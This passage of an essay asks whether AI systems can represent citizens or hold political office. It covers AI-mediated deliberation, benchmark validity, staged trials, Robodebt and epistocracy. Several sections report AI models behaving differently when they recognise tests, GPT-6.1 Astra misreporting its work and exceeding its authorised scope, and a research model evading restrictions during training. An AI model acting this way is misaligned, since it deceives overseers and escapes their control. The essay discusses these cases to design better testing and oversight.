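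The researchers also measured how much the statements reflected minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their views had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. This suggests that the wording did not neglect minority views, but people can endorse a statement without accepting what it would require of them. Everyone in a group might agree that "the state should help families who struggle with rent" and then disagree about a tax rise to pay for it.

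*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay about the Habermas Machine, warns that statements designed to win approval from a very large group might be short and bland. It suggests splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and combining the tables in stages. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. The essay also points out that the machine's simulated election is fair only if it predicts everyone's rankings equally well. If it predicted a minority's rankings as badly as in the bus example, it could discard the drafts they would have liked before anyone saw them.

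Low and colleagues found a conflict between agreement and detail on Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later uses them to write opinions and rank statements. The researchers compared ten ways of producing a group statement. The site's own method, in which agents write statements and rank them, produced the statements that agents most often recognised as their own. But two AI judges gave these statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements produced by a single request to a language model to "be specific" scored 3.9 and 2.9, though one of the judges found them much less representative. AI systems did all the judging, and the comparison covered only ten discussions, so it is not known whether the users would agree.

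The agents also tended to sound alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase, although almost all the agents had substantial notes about their users. Opinions were more varied when an agent had first interviewed its user about the topic, but the researchers had only 33 such opinions.

### A guarantee for large groups

When people disagree, a single statement meant to represent them all may have to be vague. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz, Parkes, Procaccia et al., 2023) instead proposes producing a short list of statements that represent different groups. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually starts with a fixed list of options, but in this approach a language model can write new ones.

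The researchers first imagine a perfect assistant that can predict how much a given person would like a given statement and can write the new statement that would best suit a given set of people. They prove that a procedure using this assistant represents every large enough group. They then test how well a real language model can stand in for the assistant.

Suppose 100 people are to have five statements, each representing 20 of them. The guarantee is that if any 20 people would all rate some possible statement as "excellent", whether or not anyone has written it yet, at least one of them gets a statement he or she rates at least that highly. Because this covers every such group of 20, it also protects most members of larger groups. If 50 people would all rate the same possible statement as excellent, at most 19 of them can get a statement they rate lower, since 20 such people would violate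 the guarantee. At least 31 of the 50 must therefore get a statement they rate as excellent or better.

In a trial on abortion policy with 100 representative Americans, 84 said that the list of five statements represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is impressive on a divisive subject, but the mathematical guarantee depends on perfect answers from the model, and a real model may misjudge some groups more than others. Even with perfect answers, a group of 15 would have no guarantee. A country can also have only one abortion law, so someone still has to choose between the five statements or find a compromise.

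### Fair results and even-handed answers

Even if a system knows exactly what everyone wants, the result depends on how it counts their votes. Suppose a town has €100,000 to spend on projects that cost €20,000 each. Sixty residents want five road repairs, and the other 40 want two parks. If the town funds the most popular projects, the 60 get all five repairs and the 40 get nothing.

Aarau used a method called equal shares, which divides the budget equally among voters and spends each person's share only on projects they support. In the example, each resident would control €1,000, so the 60 could afford three road repairs and the 40 could afford both parks. Majumdar and colleagues found that proportional methods like this one are also less affected by an AI system's mistakes. When they replaced human votes with the models' predictions, the winning projects stayed much closer to those chosen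 by the human votes under proportional methods than when the most popular projects simply won.

AI developers usually test fairness differently, by checking whether a chatbot treats political opponents alike. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such tests in 2025. Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as one for an essay supporting higher taxes and one for an essay opposing them. Another language model checks whether the chatbot put equal effort into both replies, acknowledged opposing arguments, and refused one request but not the other. OpenAI's test asks about the same topic in several ways, with wording that ranges from neutral to heavily left- or right-leaning. A model grades the replies for faults such as presenting only one side, dismissing the user's view, or offering a political opinion as the chatbot's own.

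These are sensible tests for a chatbot that millions of people consult. But a system that can write equally good essays for and against raising housing benefit would still have to choose one level if it set the benefit. If it also drew up 200 local budgets and cut rural buses before city buses in every one, its essays about transport could still be balanced. Testers would have to examine the budgets to find the pattern. They could also swap the details of a rural area and a city, leaving only the names unchanged, and see whether the cuts depended on the names or the details.

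Treating both sides alike can also be the wrong aim for a representative. If 90% of residents want the council to rebuild a dangerous junction, a system that gives each side equal weight does not represent them. An instruction to be fair can also make a system less accurate. When Qi and colleagues told Claude to avoid under-representing the views of each voter's racial or ethnic community, its error for Native American voters in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, because it already overestimated their support for the Democrats and the instruction increased that overestimate. The group contained only 89 people, so the figures are uncertain, but Claude's worst error for any racial group also more than doubled in the 2012 data.

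### Views that change through argument

The discussion so far treats people's views as something a system can collect and act on, but many democratic theorists would object that people form their views partly by arguing with one another. A resident who opposes a hostel for homeless people may change her mind after talking to someone who has slept rough, and a system that relied on her earlier opinion would then misrepresent her. Tantum's *Democracy on Mars 3*, an essay otherwise hopeful about AI representatives, accepts that democracy should also bring communities together and build mutual respect, which a system that only adds up individual preferences does not do.

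The Habermas Machine results support the objection. Tessler and colleagues ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population, who met for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. A system that had perfectly recorded everyone's opening views would have found that most participants did not support easier entry for asylum seekers, which was no longer true three weeks later.

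One response is to let people argue before recording their views, perhaps with a machine's help. In these experiments, however, participants wrote to the machine and read its statements but never spoke to one another. The essay on AI mediation acknowledges that this may lose the trust and empathy people build face to face, although it also notes that small meetings leave out most of the people a policy affects.

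Habermas's name may not suit the machine well, either. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want deliberation to aim at consensus, so a machine built to maximise agreement could work against deliberation. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of what they still dispute.

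Defenders of AI representatives could also reply that an election is itself a snapshot, since a government may act for four or five years on votes cast on a single day. But voters have usually heard weeks of argument before an election, and they can complain to their representatives afterwards. Habermolt users have a similar power, since they can correct anything an agent has written for them. Of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only eight ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. The site also cannot distinguish users who caught a mistake from those who changed their minds.

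A bolder reply is that a system could predict what people would think after a good discussion. Researchers could test this by having it record its predictions before a citizens' assembly meets and comparing them with the members' final views. But someone would have to decide which discussion to simulate, because people who hear from a landlord may end up with different views from people who hear from a tenant. In *Democracy on Mars 5*, Tantum raises the related problem of whether a representative system should serve what people want now, what is good for them in the long run, or what they would want if they knew more. Even if the prediction were right, the real citizens would not have had the discussion, so they would have to live under a policy they still opposed on the grounds that discussion would have changed their minds.

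## Do good test results predict good conduct in office?

In tests, a system might forecast rent arrears accurately, apply the benefit rules correctly and predict how residents would vote on a bus route, but it could still do worse once it had real power. The tests may have measured a narrower ability than the job requires, and people may start trying to manipulate the system. Disasters may be too rare to appear in a trial. The system may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

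### What a benchmark measures

A written driving exam is a good test of whether people know the traffic rules but a poor test of whether they can drive. As a test of driving ability, it would have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare language models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Most designers defined the ability they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About half gave evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability, and only 16% used statistics to show how uncertain their comparisons were. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better.

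People disagree deeply about what good political judgement is. A benchmark for it might consist of 500 written policy problems, each with the relevant facts and four options, but a minister often has to find the facts first. Suppose rent arrears jump in one city, and officials send the housing minister a memo with four possible benefit levels. A minister with good judgement might call the city and learn that its payment software has been failing for six weeks, so none of the four levels would help. A system could score 95% on the benchmark without ever making an inquiry like that, because whoever wrote the problems had already selected the relevant facts.

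The choice of test cases can mislead too. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles larger ones. Similarly, a test of benefit decisions built from published appeals would include only people who appealed and leave out others, such as tenants who never open official letters.

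The most direct check would be to compare systems' test scores with their later performance in office. Nobody can do this yet for political decisions, because hardly any system has held power long enough to have a record. For now, assessors can follow one of Bean and colleagues' recommendations and measure the parts of an ability separately. This at least shows which parts nobody has tested.

### When people adapt to the system

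Suppose a system sets housing benefit every three months in line with advertised rents. When tested on ten years of old adverts, it tracks real rents closely, because nobody had a reason to distort those adverts. Once it is in use, landlords notice that higher advertised rents lead to higher benefits, which gives them a reason to post fake adverts. In a town with 1,000 adverts averaging €800 a month, 200 fake ones at €1,400 would raise the average to €900.

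A statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control something. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

People try to manipulate ministers too, but they cannot practise on a copy of the minister. A company with access to the same language model as the government could try 10,000 versions of a bid overnight and submit the one that scored best. Testers should therefore hire a team to try to trick the AI system, and reward the team for succeeding.

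AI companies already do some of this. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October 2026, resisted malicious instructions meant to divert it from its task well. That resistance would help against a dishonest bidder who hides an instruction in the small print, but not against the fake rent adverts, which contain no instructions.

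### Errors too rare to see

A short trial will show whether a system often makes small mistakes, but probably not whether it makes a catastrophic one once in 5,000 decisions.

Suppose the chance of a grave error is p on every decision. The chance of getting through n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were larger than that, a run with no grave errors would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate after such a run, and call this the rule of three.

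| Trials without a grave error | Upper bound on the error rate | Grave errors this allows in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A system that makes 300 decisions without a grave error could still make 100 grave errors in the next 10,000. At 95% confidence, showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a grave error. If testing produces one grave error, the upper bound on the rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so testers would need roughly 470 trials instead of 300 to rule out a rate above 1%.

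Companies can also get an error-free test result by trying often enough. A system that makes grave errors 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without one. If a company submits 20 such systems, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Testers therefore have to count the failed attempts as well.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real decisions. Three hundred versions of the same recession are closer to one trial than to 300, because a system that misunderstands one version will probably misunderstand the rest.

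A benefits agency may decide thousands of claims a month, so 30,000 trials are feasible. A finance minister sets one budget a year. Decisions about going to war are rarer still, and no two wars are similar enough to count as repeated trials. War games can add trials, but only slowly. Even if neither side had used a nuclear weapon in any of Payne's 21 games, the rate of nuclear use could still have been as high as about 14% under the rule, and that limit would apply only to games.

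### Behaviour under test

AI models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra.

A procurement system that refuses a test bribe from "Example Construction Ltd" may have done so because it rejects bribes or because the name revealed the test. If the system can recognize tests, even 30,000 trials without misbehavior put an upper limit only on how often it misbehaves when tested.

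Testers can make this harder by using real records and mixing test cases into ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating the model's use on the company's own coding work. A government could do something similar with a ministry's old files, provided the model had not seen them in training.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a mandate

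In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and less reliable at staying within its authorised scope. It would continue with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

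A test that looked only at finished tasks would have favoured the new model. The same thing could happen with a political mandate. Suppose parliament lets a system set the level of housing benefit but not decide who is eligible. The system works out that excluding students would pay for a large increase for families with children, and it changes the eligibility rules. If fewer families then lost their homes, a test based on homelessness would reward the system even though it had made a decision that parliament had kept for itself.

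Testers therefore need cases in which the system can get a better result only by exceeding its mandate. They should count how often it does so and how often it admits doing so afterwards. They also need cases in which the system has full authority but runs into an obstacle, because a system that asked permission at every step would never exceed its mandate but would be useless. Jain described the same trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", and said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness.

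An AI system can become more capable without becoming less restrained. OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Terra scored 15 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Terra on a test of professional tasks, at a medium setting, and was also more likely to stay within scope and disclose its limitations. A capability score is therefore a poor guide to whether a system will keep to its mandate. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers obedience to restrictions separately, and a government should also consider it separately.

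### A staged route to office

Before medicines regulators approve a drug that has done well in the laboratory, they expect trials that start small and involve more people only if the early results are good. A government could test an AI system for political decisions in a similar way, moving from simulation to a shadow trial, a randomised pilot, a limited term and then renewal. Before each stage, it should write down which results would end the trial, because people who have spent years on a project can usually find a reason to continue.

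An AI system might run a hardship fund, deciding each month how much extra help with rent to give tenants in each of 40 towns.

In a *simulation*, the system runs an invented fund for invented tenants. Testers can put it through a recession, a flood and a cyberattack in an afternoon, and repeat rare emergencies thousands of times. They cannot learn how real tenants and landlords would respond, because the invented ones behave as their designers expect. Zheng and colleagues' tax game had a similar problem. If the system breaks a legal limit or exceeds its mandate even once in simulation, it should go back to its developers.

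A *shadow trial* uses real cases, but the system's decisions have no effect. Each month the system and the officials work from the same records to the same deadline, and testers compare their decisions. A year would produce 480 pairs of decisions. If 60 pairs differ substantially, experts can review them without knowing which decisions came from the system. The experts should separate factual and legal errors from differences over priorities. They should also review some of the other 420 pairs, since the officials and the system may have made the same mistake.

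The shadow trial shows how the system handles late, missing and contradictory records, but not what effects its decisions would have had, because no tenant receives the money and landlords have no reason to manipulate a system without power. Even if the system made no grave errors in 480 decisions, its true rate of grave errors could still be about 0.6%, or higher if the towns' cases are similar to one another. The trial should end if the system makes a grave error or makes more factual and legal errors than the officials do.

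In a *randomised pilot*, the system makes real decisions in 20 of 40 towns, picked at random, while officials keep making them in the other 20. If evictions fall much further in the system's towns, the system is probably the reason. Without random selection, a government might choose towns that were already doing well and credit the system with their success.

The decisions in a pilot should be reversible, but fewer decisions are reversible than it may seem. Officials can correct next month's payment, but they cannot easily undo an eviction, so they would need a reserve to help any tenant whom the system had put at risk of eviction. The pilot also provides little evidence of effects that take ten years to appear, or that arise only when the whole country uses the system, such as a general rise in rents. Officials should end the pilot if evictions in the towns using the system exceed those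 elsewhere by more than a margin set in advance.

The next stage is a *limited term with override*, lasting perhaps two years. The system runs the fund in 35 towns, and officials can reverse any of its decisions. They keep full control of the other five, chosen at random, so that the government can still compare the system with officials. By now people know the system will be in charge for some time, so they have a stronger reason to look for ways to manipulate it.

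The officials who can override the AI's decisions need testing too. Their supervisors could slip 50 deliberately bad decisions into the queue, with a safeguard to block any payments, and record how many the officials catch and how quickly. Speed can matter a great deal. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model, not GPT-6.1 Astra, got around restrictions meant to keep it offline during training. Monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

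The government should end the term early if the system hides what it has done or exceeds its mandate, or if officials miss most of the planted errors. Even a perfect term would not show how the system would behave if nobody could override it, so completing one can never qualify a system to rule without override.

At the end of the term, the system's authority should lapse unless the government renews it. By then the government can review two years of real decisions and the results from the five comparison towns. It should refuse to renew if the system no longer does better than the officials, or if too few officials still know how to run the fund without it.

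A new version of the system should not be judged by the old version's record. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its scope, although its name suggests a small update. Each update should go through at least the simulation and the shadow trial again. Success with a hardship fund is also weak evidence that the system could set the national budget.

Decisions about war could not go beyond the shadow trial because they cannot be reversed, and the trial might include only one such decision.

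### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went badly wrong despite a pilot and a limited release. The scheme began in 2015 and tried to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It divided the income that employers had reported to the tax office evenly among the fortnights in the period, then compared the result with what each person had reported. If people could not explain the difference, or never replied, it usually treated the average as their real income and demanded money back.

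Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits. The system spreads her earnings over 26 fortnights and counts A$1,000 as income in each. It then bills her for benefits she was fully entitled to.

The software had faults, but it would have created false debts even if it had followed its specification perfectly. A tester who compared its output with the specification would have marked the woman's debt as correct. The specification was wrong because Australian law based benefits on what people earned each fortnight. Officials used averages instead, which in effect changed a rule that parliament had made.

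Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed.

Another warning came in the 2015 pilot work, when only about 40% of people made contact. At that rate, the automated system would probably calculate most debts from averages without hearing from the people concerned. Nobody evaluated the pilot properly. In September 2016 the scheme grew from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people.

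An outside check also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while they prepared the cabinet proposal. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred.

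The government stopped using averages as the only evidence of a debt in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that they were not enough to prove one. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.75 billion of debts. Before the refunds, people had spent years worrying about debts they did not owe.

A lawyer could easily have checked whether the scheme was lawful by comparing the specification with the statute before anyone wrote any software. Lawyers did roughly that in 2014, but their advice did not reach cabinet. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on the question. It also recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. The National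 Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process.

A government testing an AI system for the hardship fund should settle the system's legal basis before the simulation begins, and check it again whenever developers change the rules. Otherwise, testers may spend years measuring the accuracy of decisions the system has no legal right to make.

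### Do politicians face a comparable test?

No minister has made 30,000 trial decisions without error before taking office. Many politicians do advance in stages, serving on a local council or in a junior post before they run a department. In Britain, the opposition also appoints shadow ministers, who say what they would do but have no power to do it, though nobody systematically scores them against the real ministers.

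Elections have some of the same weaknesses as AI tests. A campaign measures how well someone campaigns, which is only part of governing, and candidates know that voters are watching. A prime minister may also have to decide whether to start a war without ever having faced one.

A defender of the AI system could object that it is being held to a stricter standard than human officials. Suppose officials make grave errors in 2% of decisions, and the system has made none in 300 independent and realistic trials. These results suggest that its error rate is below 1%, which is lower than the officials', though they do not show that it is safe. Rejecting it because it has not completed 30,000 trials could increase the number of grave errors.

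It is still reasonable to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person, because people have long experience of which human abilities usually go together. A woman who has run a city's finances well for ten years can almost certainly recognise an absurd budget request, even if nobody has tested her on one. AI abilities are less predictable. For example, language models chose legally correct outcomes in one experiment but reasoned badly in a Polish law exam.

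Many public bodies may also use the same system. Suppose 300 councils each have a 1% chance of making a grave error in any year. If they rely on separate officials whose errors are unrelated, about three councils will make one each year. If they all use one system and the errors have a common cause, most years will have no grave errors, but about once a century all 300 councils will err together. The average number of errors is the same, but a country can rescue three councils much more easily than 300.

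AI systems are also much easier to test than ministers. Testers can run a system through 1,000 versions of the same crisis overnight, which no minister would agree to, so it is sometimes fair to require more of the system.

Where officials already make the decisions, the fairest comparison is to give them the same cases as the machine, including the planted errors and the attempts at manipulation. This would be worth doing even if the machine did worse, because a ministry may not know how often its own officials make grave errors.

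## Would greater competence give a machine the right to rule?

Suppose an AI system runs the hardship fund better than officials do and passes every test anyone can think of. Later systems do the same with housing benefit and then the national budget, until nobody can find a political decision that people make better than machines. The government might then propose to let the machine rule because it knows best. Plato made a similar case for philosophers, and the modern debate about epistocracy is mostly about whether knowledgeable citizens should have more power than others. Only some of the arguments in that debate apply to machines.

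### Experts and bosses

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan summarises how Estlund divides the case for epistocracy into three tenets:

1. *Truth*: at least some political questions have correct answers.
2. *Knowledge*: some citizens know more of these answers than others.
3. *Authority*: their greater knowledge justifies giving them political authority over people who know less.

Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the third as an expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of thinking that expertise is enough to give someone authority over others. A nutritionist may know what a man should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to make him eat it.

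High test scores could support the knowledge tenet, which holds that some know better than others what political decisions should be made, at least where testers can score answers against a standard that doesn't depend on the decision procedure. The scores have no bearing on the authority tenet, which holds that those who know better should therefore have political authority over others.

The nutritionist is an imperfect comparison. If she leaves the man alone, he chooses his own dinner, and a bad choice mostly harms him. But someone has to set the level of housing benefit, and whoever sets it decides for other people. So "who made you boss?" is a fair question to ask ministers and voters as well as machines.

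In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund considers what might justify the power of voters. People in a democracy are still subject to the power of others, since anyone who loses a vote has to obey the law. But no citizen has any legal power over another that the other doesn't also have over them. He calls this symmetrical subjection and suggests that people may have a right against arrangements that lack it. Rule by a machine that no one could override would lack it, because the machine would have power over every citizen while none had power over it.

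Such a right might have exceptions. A father may pull a small child out of the road, because the child can't yet judge the danger. But a brilliant investor has no right to take over the savings of a neighbour who manages them sensibly. Estlund therefore thinks a gap in competence is probably not enough to justify interference. The other person must also fall below some threshold of competence, and the interference must prevent serious enough mistakes. He asks whether a large enough gap could justify epistocracy in the same way.

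Even if greater competence could give a machine the right to rule, a test showing that the machine decides better than voters would not be enough. Suppose the machine avoids 99% of serious mistakes and the voters avoid 95%. The voters may well be competent enough to keep their right to decide. An assessor would also have to show that the voters were heading for disasters that the machine would prevent.

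### A right to competent government

Brennan claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. He imagines a jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man for being Muslim. None of these juries has any authority over the defendant, even if its verdict happens to be correct.

Brennan extends this to government with his "competence principle". He argues that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, when either the decision or the decision-maker is incompetent or morally unreasonable. He applies the principle to police officers, judges and ministers, and also to voters, because they choose who holds power.

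This would be a demanding standard for a machine because it applies to each decision separately. A jury can't justify one absurd conviction by pointing out that it decided every other case well. Similarly, a tenant who lost her home through a machine's absurd decision could object even if the machine had decided 9,999 other cases well. A low error rate would therefore not be enough, and the government would need a way to find and reverse such decisions.

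The principle also concerns how a decision is reached. Brennan describes a doctor who prescribes whatever drug a witch doctor spells out with alphabet soup. Even if the drug turns out to be the right one, the doctor has acted wrongly because the method is so unreliable. The witch doctor has no record of success, but a machine could have one even if nobody can follow its reasoning. A long enough record could show that the machine's method is reliable, though it might not show that the machine is morally reasonable.

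Meeting the competence principle would not give a machine the right to rule. Brennan says that competence is at best a necessary condition for power, and that his principle leaves open whether anyone should hold power at all.

The principle could have larger consequences for people. Brennan would exclude incompetent citizens from voting, perhaps with an exam. If the standard of competence is not fixed, a very capable machine could make more people count as incompetent. A ship's captain who navigated by the stars was competent in 1750, but one who ignored satellite navigation today and hit a rock would be negligent. Brennan bases his principle partly on the claim that it is wrong to expose people to undue risk, and a risk is harder to excuse once there is an easy way to avoid it.

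But the captain can use satellite navigation and stay in command. So the competence principle supports a duty to consult the machine much more strongly than a duty to obey it. *Political Machines* also proposed a duty to consult. The exception would be a task that no human can do competently even with the machine's advice, such as responding to a cyberattack within two seconds. The machine might then be the only competent candidate, though parliament could still limit what it may do.

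### Who counts as wise?

Anyone who wants the wise to rule must also say who the wise are. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund considers John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund assumes that a government must be able to justify its authority on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. A mistaken objection can still be reasonable, but some objections don't count, such as a man's complaint that an arrangement doesn't make him king.

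Estlund grants that a good education helps people rule wisely. But educated people may share another trait that makes them rule badly. If they were more racist than other people, for example, their racism could cancel out the benefit of their education. He calls this the demographic objection.

A government could respond by giving extra votes only to a group of graduates with the right proportions of each race, class and gender. Someone might still suspect that the group had a larger share of racists than the general population, or some harmful feature nobody had thought of. Estlund's example is that educated people might be sexually frustrated and govern like puritans. He thinks such suspicions are often reasonable, and that a reasonable suspicion rules out the extra votes even if it is false.

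This makes it very hard to justify giving anyone more power for being wise. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* argues that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection, and that the objection to the others relies on questionable empirical assumptions. Brennan accepts the general requirement of reasonable justification and is willing to suppose that a voting exam would violate it, but he replies that letting incompetent people vote is a greater injustice.

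His discussion of the exam also raises a problem for tests of machines. Suppose one candidate would weaken civil liberties but help the economy, while the other would protect civil liberties but cause a recession. A voter who cares far more about civil liberties could choose sensibly without knowing any economics, but might fail an exam that included it. A machine could likewise fail a test because it lacked knowledge that its decision didn't require.

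### Does AI rule avoid these objections?

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any human or group of humans. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to the AI version.

Objections to ranking citizens are the easiest to answer. If graduates have two votes and everyone else has one, the law treats a plumber's judgement as worth less than a professor's. Under machine rule neither has a vote, so the law ranks neither above the other, and educated people can't use extra votes to favour themselves.

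Other critics doubt that the supposed experts would decide better. Aristotle pointed out that even the wisest person would usually do better by deliberating with others, just as several top students working together would beat the best of them on a test. Gibbons (2022), in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, discusses María Pía Méndez's objection that a group of similar, well-informed citizens would lack reliable information about what less informed citizens want. Donahue's definition excludes both problems by stipulating that the machine does better than any group of people. Aristotle made an exception for someone so much wiser than everyone else that they would gain nothing by consulting others, and he thought it would be ridiculous for others to rule over such a person.

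But a real government would have to find out whether its machine met the definition. Estlund's demographic objection requires only a reasonable suspicion, and people could reasonably suspect that a machine had a hidden tendency to favour the company that built it. Testers could examine the machine much more thoroughly than they could examine a million graduates, which would make some suspicions less reasonable. They still could not rule out every hidden flaw, especially if the machine could tell when it was being tested. The people who built and maintained the machine might also become an elite, even if the law gave them no extra votes.

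According to *Epistocracy and Public Interests*, another advantage of universal suffrage is that governments must consider the interests of everyone who can vote or risk losing power. An AI ruler that no one could override would not face that risk, so it would not have this incentive. Its designers could give it the aim of serving everyone, but voters could do nothing if it stopped pursuing that aim.

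These doubts are all instrumental, meaning they concern the results of AI rule. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) contrasts them with non-instrumental objections, such as the claim that imposing values on people is wrong whatever the consequences. Better evidence about a machine's decisions could answer the instrumental objections but not the non-instrumental ones.

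### Collective moral achievement

Donahue argues that epistocracy has a more basic flaw, which is that no form of it gives a people, as opposed to individuals, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection and offers it as a new reason to value democracy.

Suppose the citizens of one country argue for years about homelessness, then vote to pay higher taxes so that everyone has a home. In a second country, a machine imposes the same tax and builds the same homes. People who were homeless are equally well off in both countries, but only the first country's citizens can be proud of what they decided together. People in the second country can still do good as individuals, by volunteering at a shelter or giving money away, but collectively they have only obeyed the machine.

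Unlike doubts about a machine's competence, Donahue's objection does not get weaker as machines improve. A parent who does a child's homework takes something away from the child even if every answer is right. Donahue thinks his objection should guide how we use digital technology in politics, however good the technology becomes at finding correct decisions.

Donahue's objection seems to require that a people can act in some sense. Estlund doubts that democracy can rest on the rights of a collective agent. He notes that philosophers still disagree about whether such agents exist, and that even if they do, they may not matter morally apart from their members. But the objection may not require a collective agent with rights. An orchestra can play a symphony well, and its members can be proud of their part in it, even if the orchestra has no rights of its own.

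Courts and central banks are a harder test for Donahue's objection, because citizens do not decide constitutional cases or set interest rates. But Donahue objects to the lack of an *adequate* opportunity to make collective decisions, not to every loss of them. A people that leaves interest rates to a central bank can still decide whether to house the homeless or go to war, and few nations would be proud of having set a rate at 3.75% instead of 4%. Constitutional courts take away more, because they sometimes decide major moral questions, such as whether the state may execute people. Even so, the judges are citizens, elected politicians often appoint them, and a large enough majority can usually amend the constitution.

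The objection is therefore strong against a machine that makes all the important decisions and weak against one that runs a hardship fund. Its strength against a machine with a wide mandate depends on what is left for people to decide.

A people could also achieve something by choosing and supervising the machine. A country that sets up a good public health service can be proud of it, although most of its citizens never treat a patient. Citizens who debated what a machine should aim for, paid for proper tests and corrected its mistakes could be proud in the same way. But if they voted once to let it rule for ever, people born after the vote would have no part in the achievement. Supervision also has to involve real choices, so officials who approved every decision within seconds would achieve little on the citizens' behalf.

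A more serious weakness of the objection is that citizens who have the chance to do right may do wrong instead. The citizens of the first country might have voted to leave people on the streets. A homeless woman could fairly ask why she should risk another winter outside so that her neighbours can have the chance to be generous. Collective achievement may be worth somewhat worse decisions, but it seems a poor reason to accept a famine that a machine would have prevented.

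### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that better judgement could help to justify authority under certain conditions. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do (Rost, 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). For example, walkers who are lost in fog and need to reach a mountain hut have good reason to follow a guide who knows the way, even when she turns in a direction that looks wrong.

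A town could have the same kind of reason to follow a machine. Suppose its residents ought to help neighbours facing eviction. Each could give €10 a month to whoever asked, but they would miss people too ashamed to ask. A system that collected €10 from everyone and sent it where it prevented the most evictions would help the residents do what they already had reason to do.

If this were the only condition, the nutritionist could command the man too, since her diet would help him stay healthy. A defender of the service conception could reply that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. People could then disagree about which political decisions are among them.

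Walkers can follow a guide without understanding how she finds the way, but they need to know that she usually finds it. Otherwise they can't tell whether she is competent or merely confident. According to Rost, Raz limits his account to cases in which people can still judge an authority's performance for themselves.

People can check some parts of a machine's record much more easily than others. Residents can count evictions before and after the system takes over. But if it closed the library to pay for extra help for tenants, they could not tell from those counts whether the help was worth losing the library.

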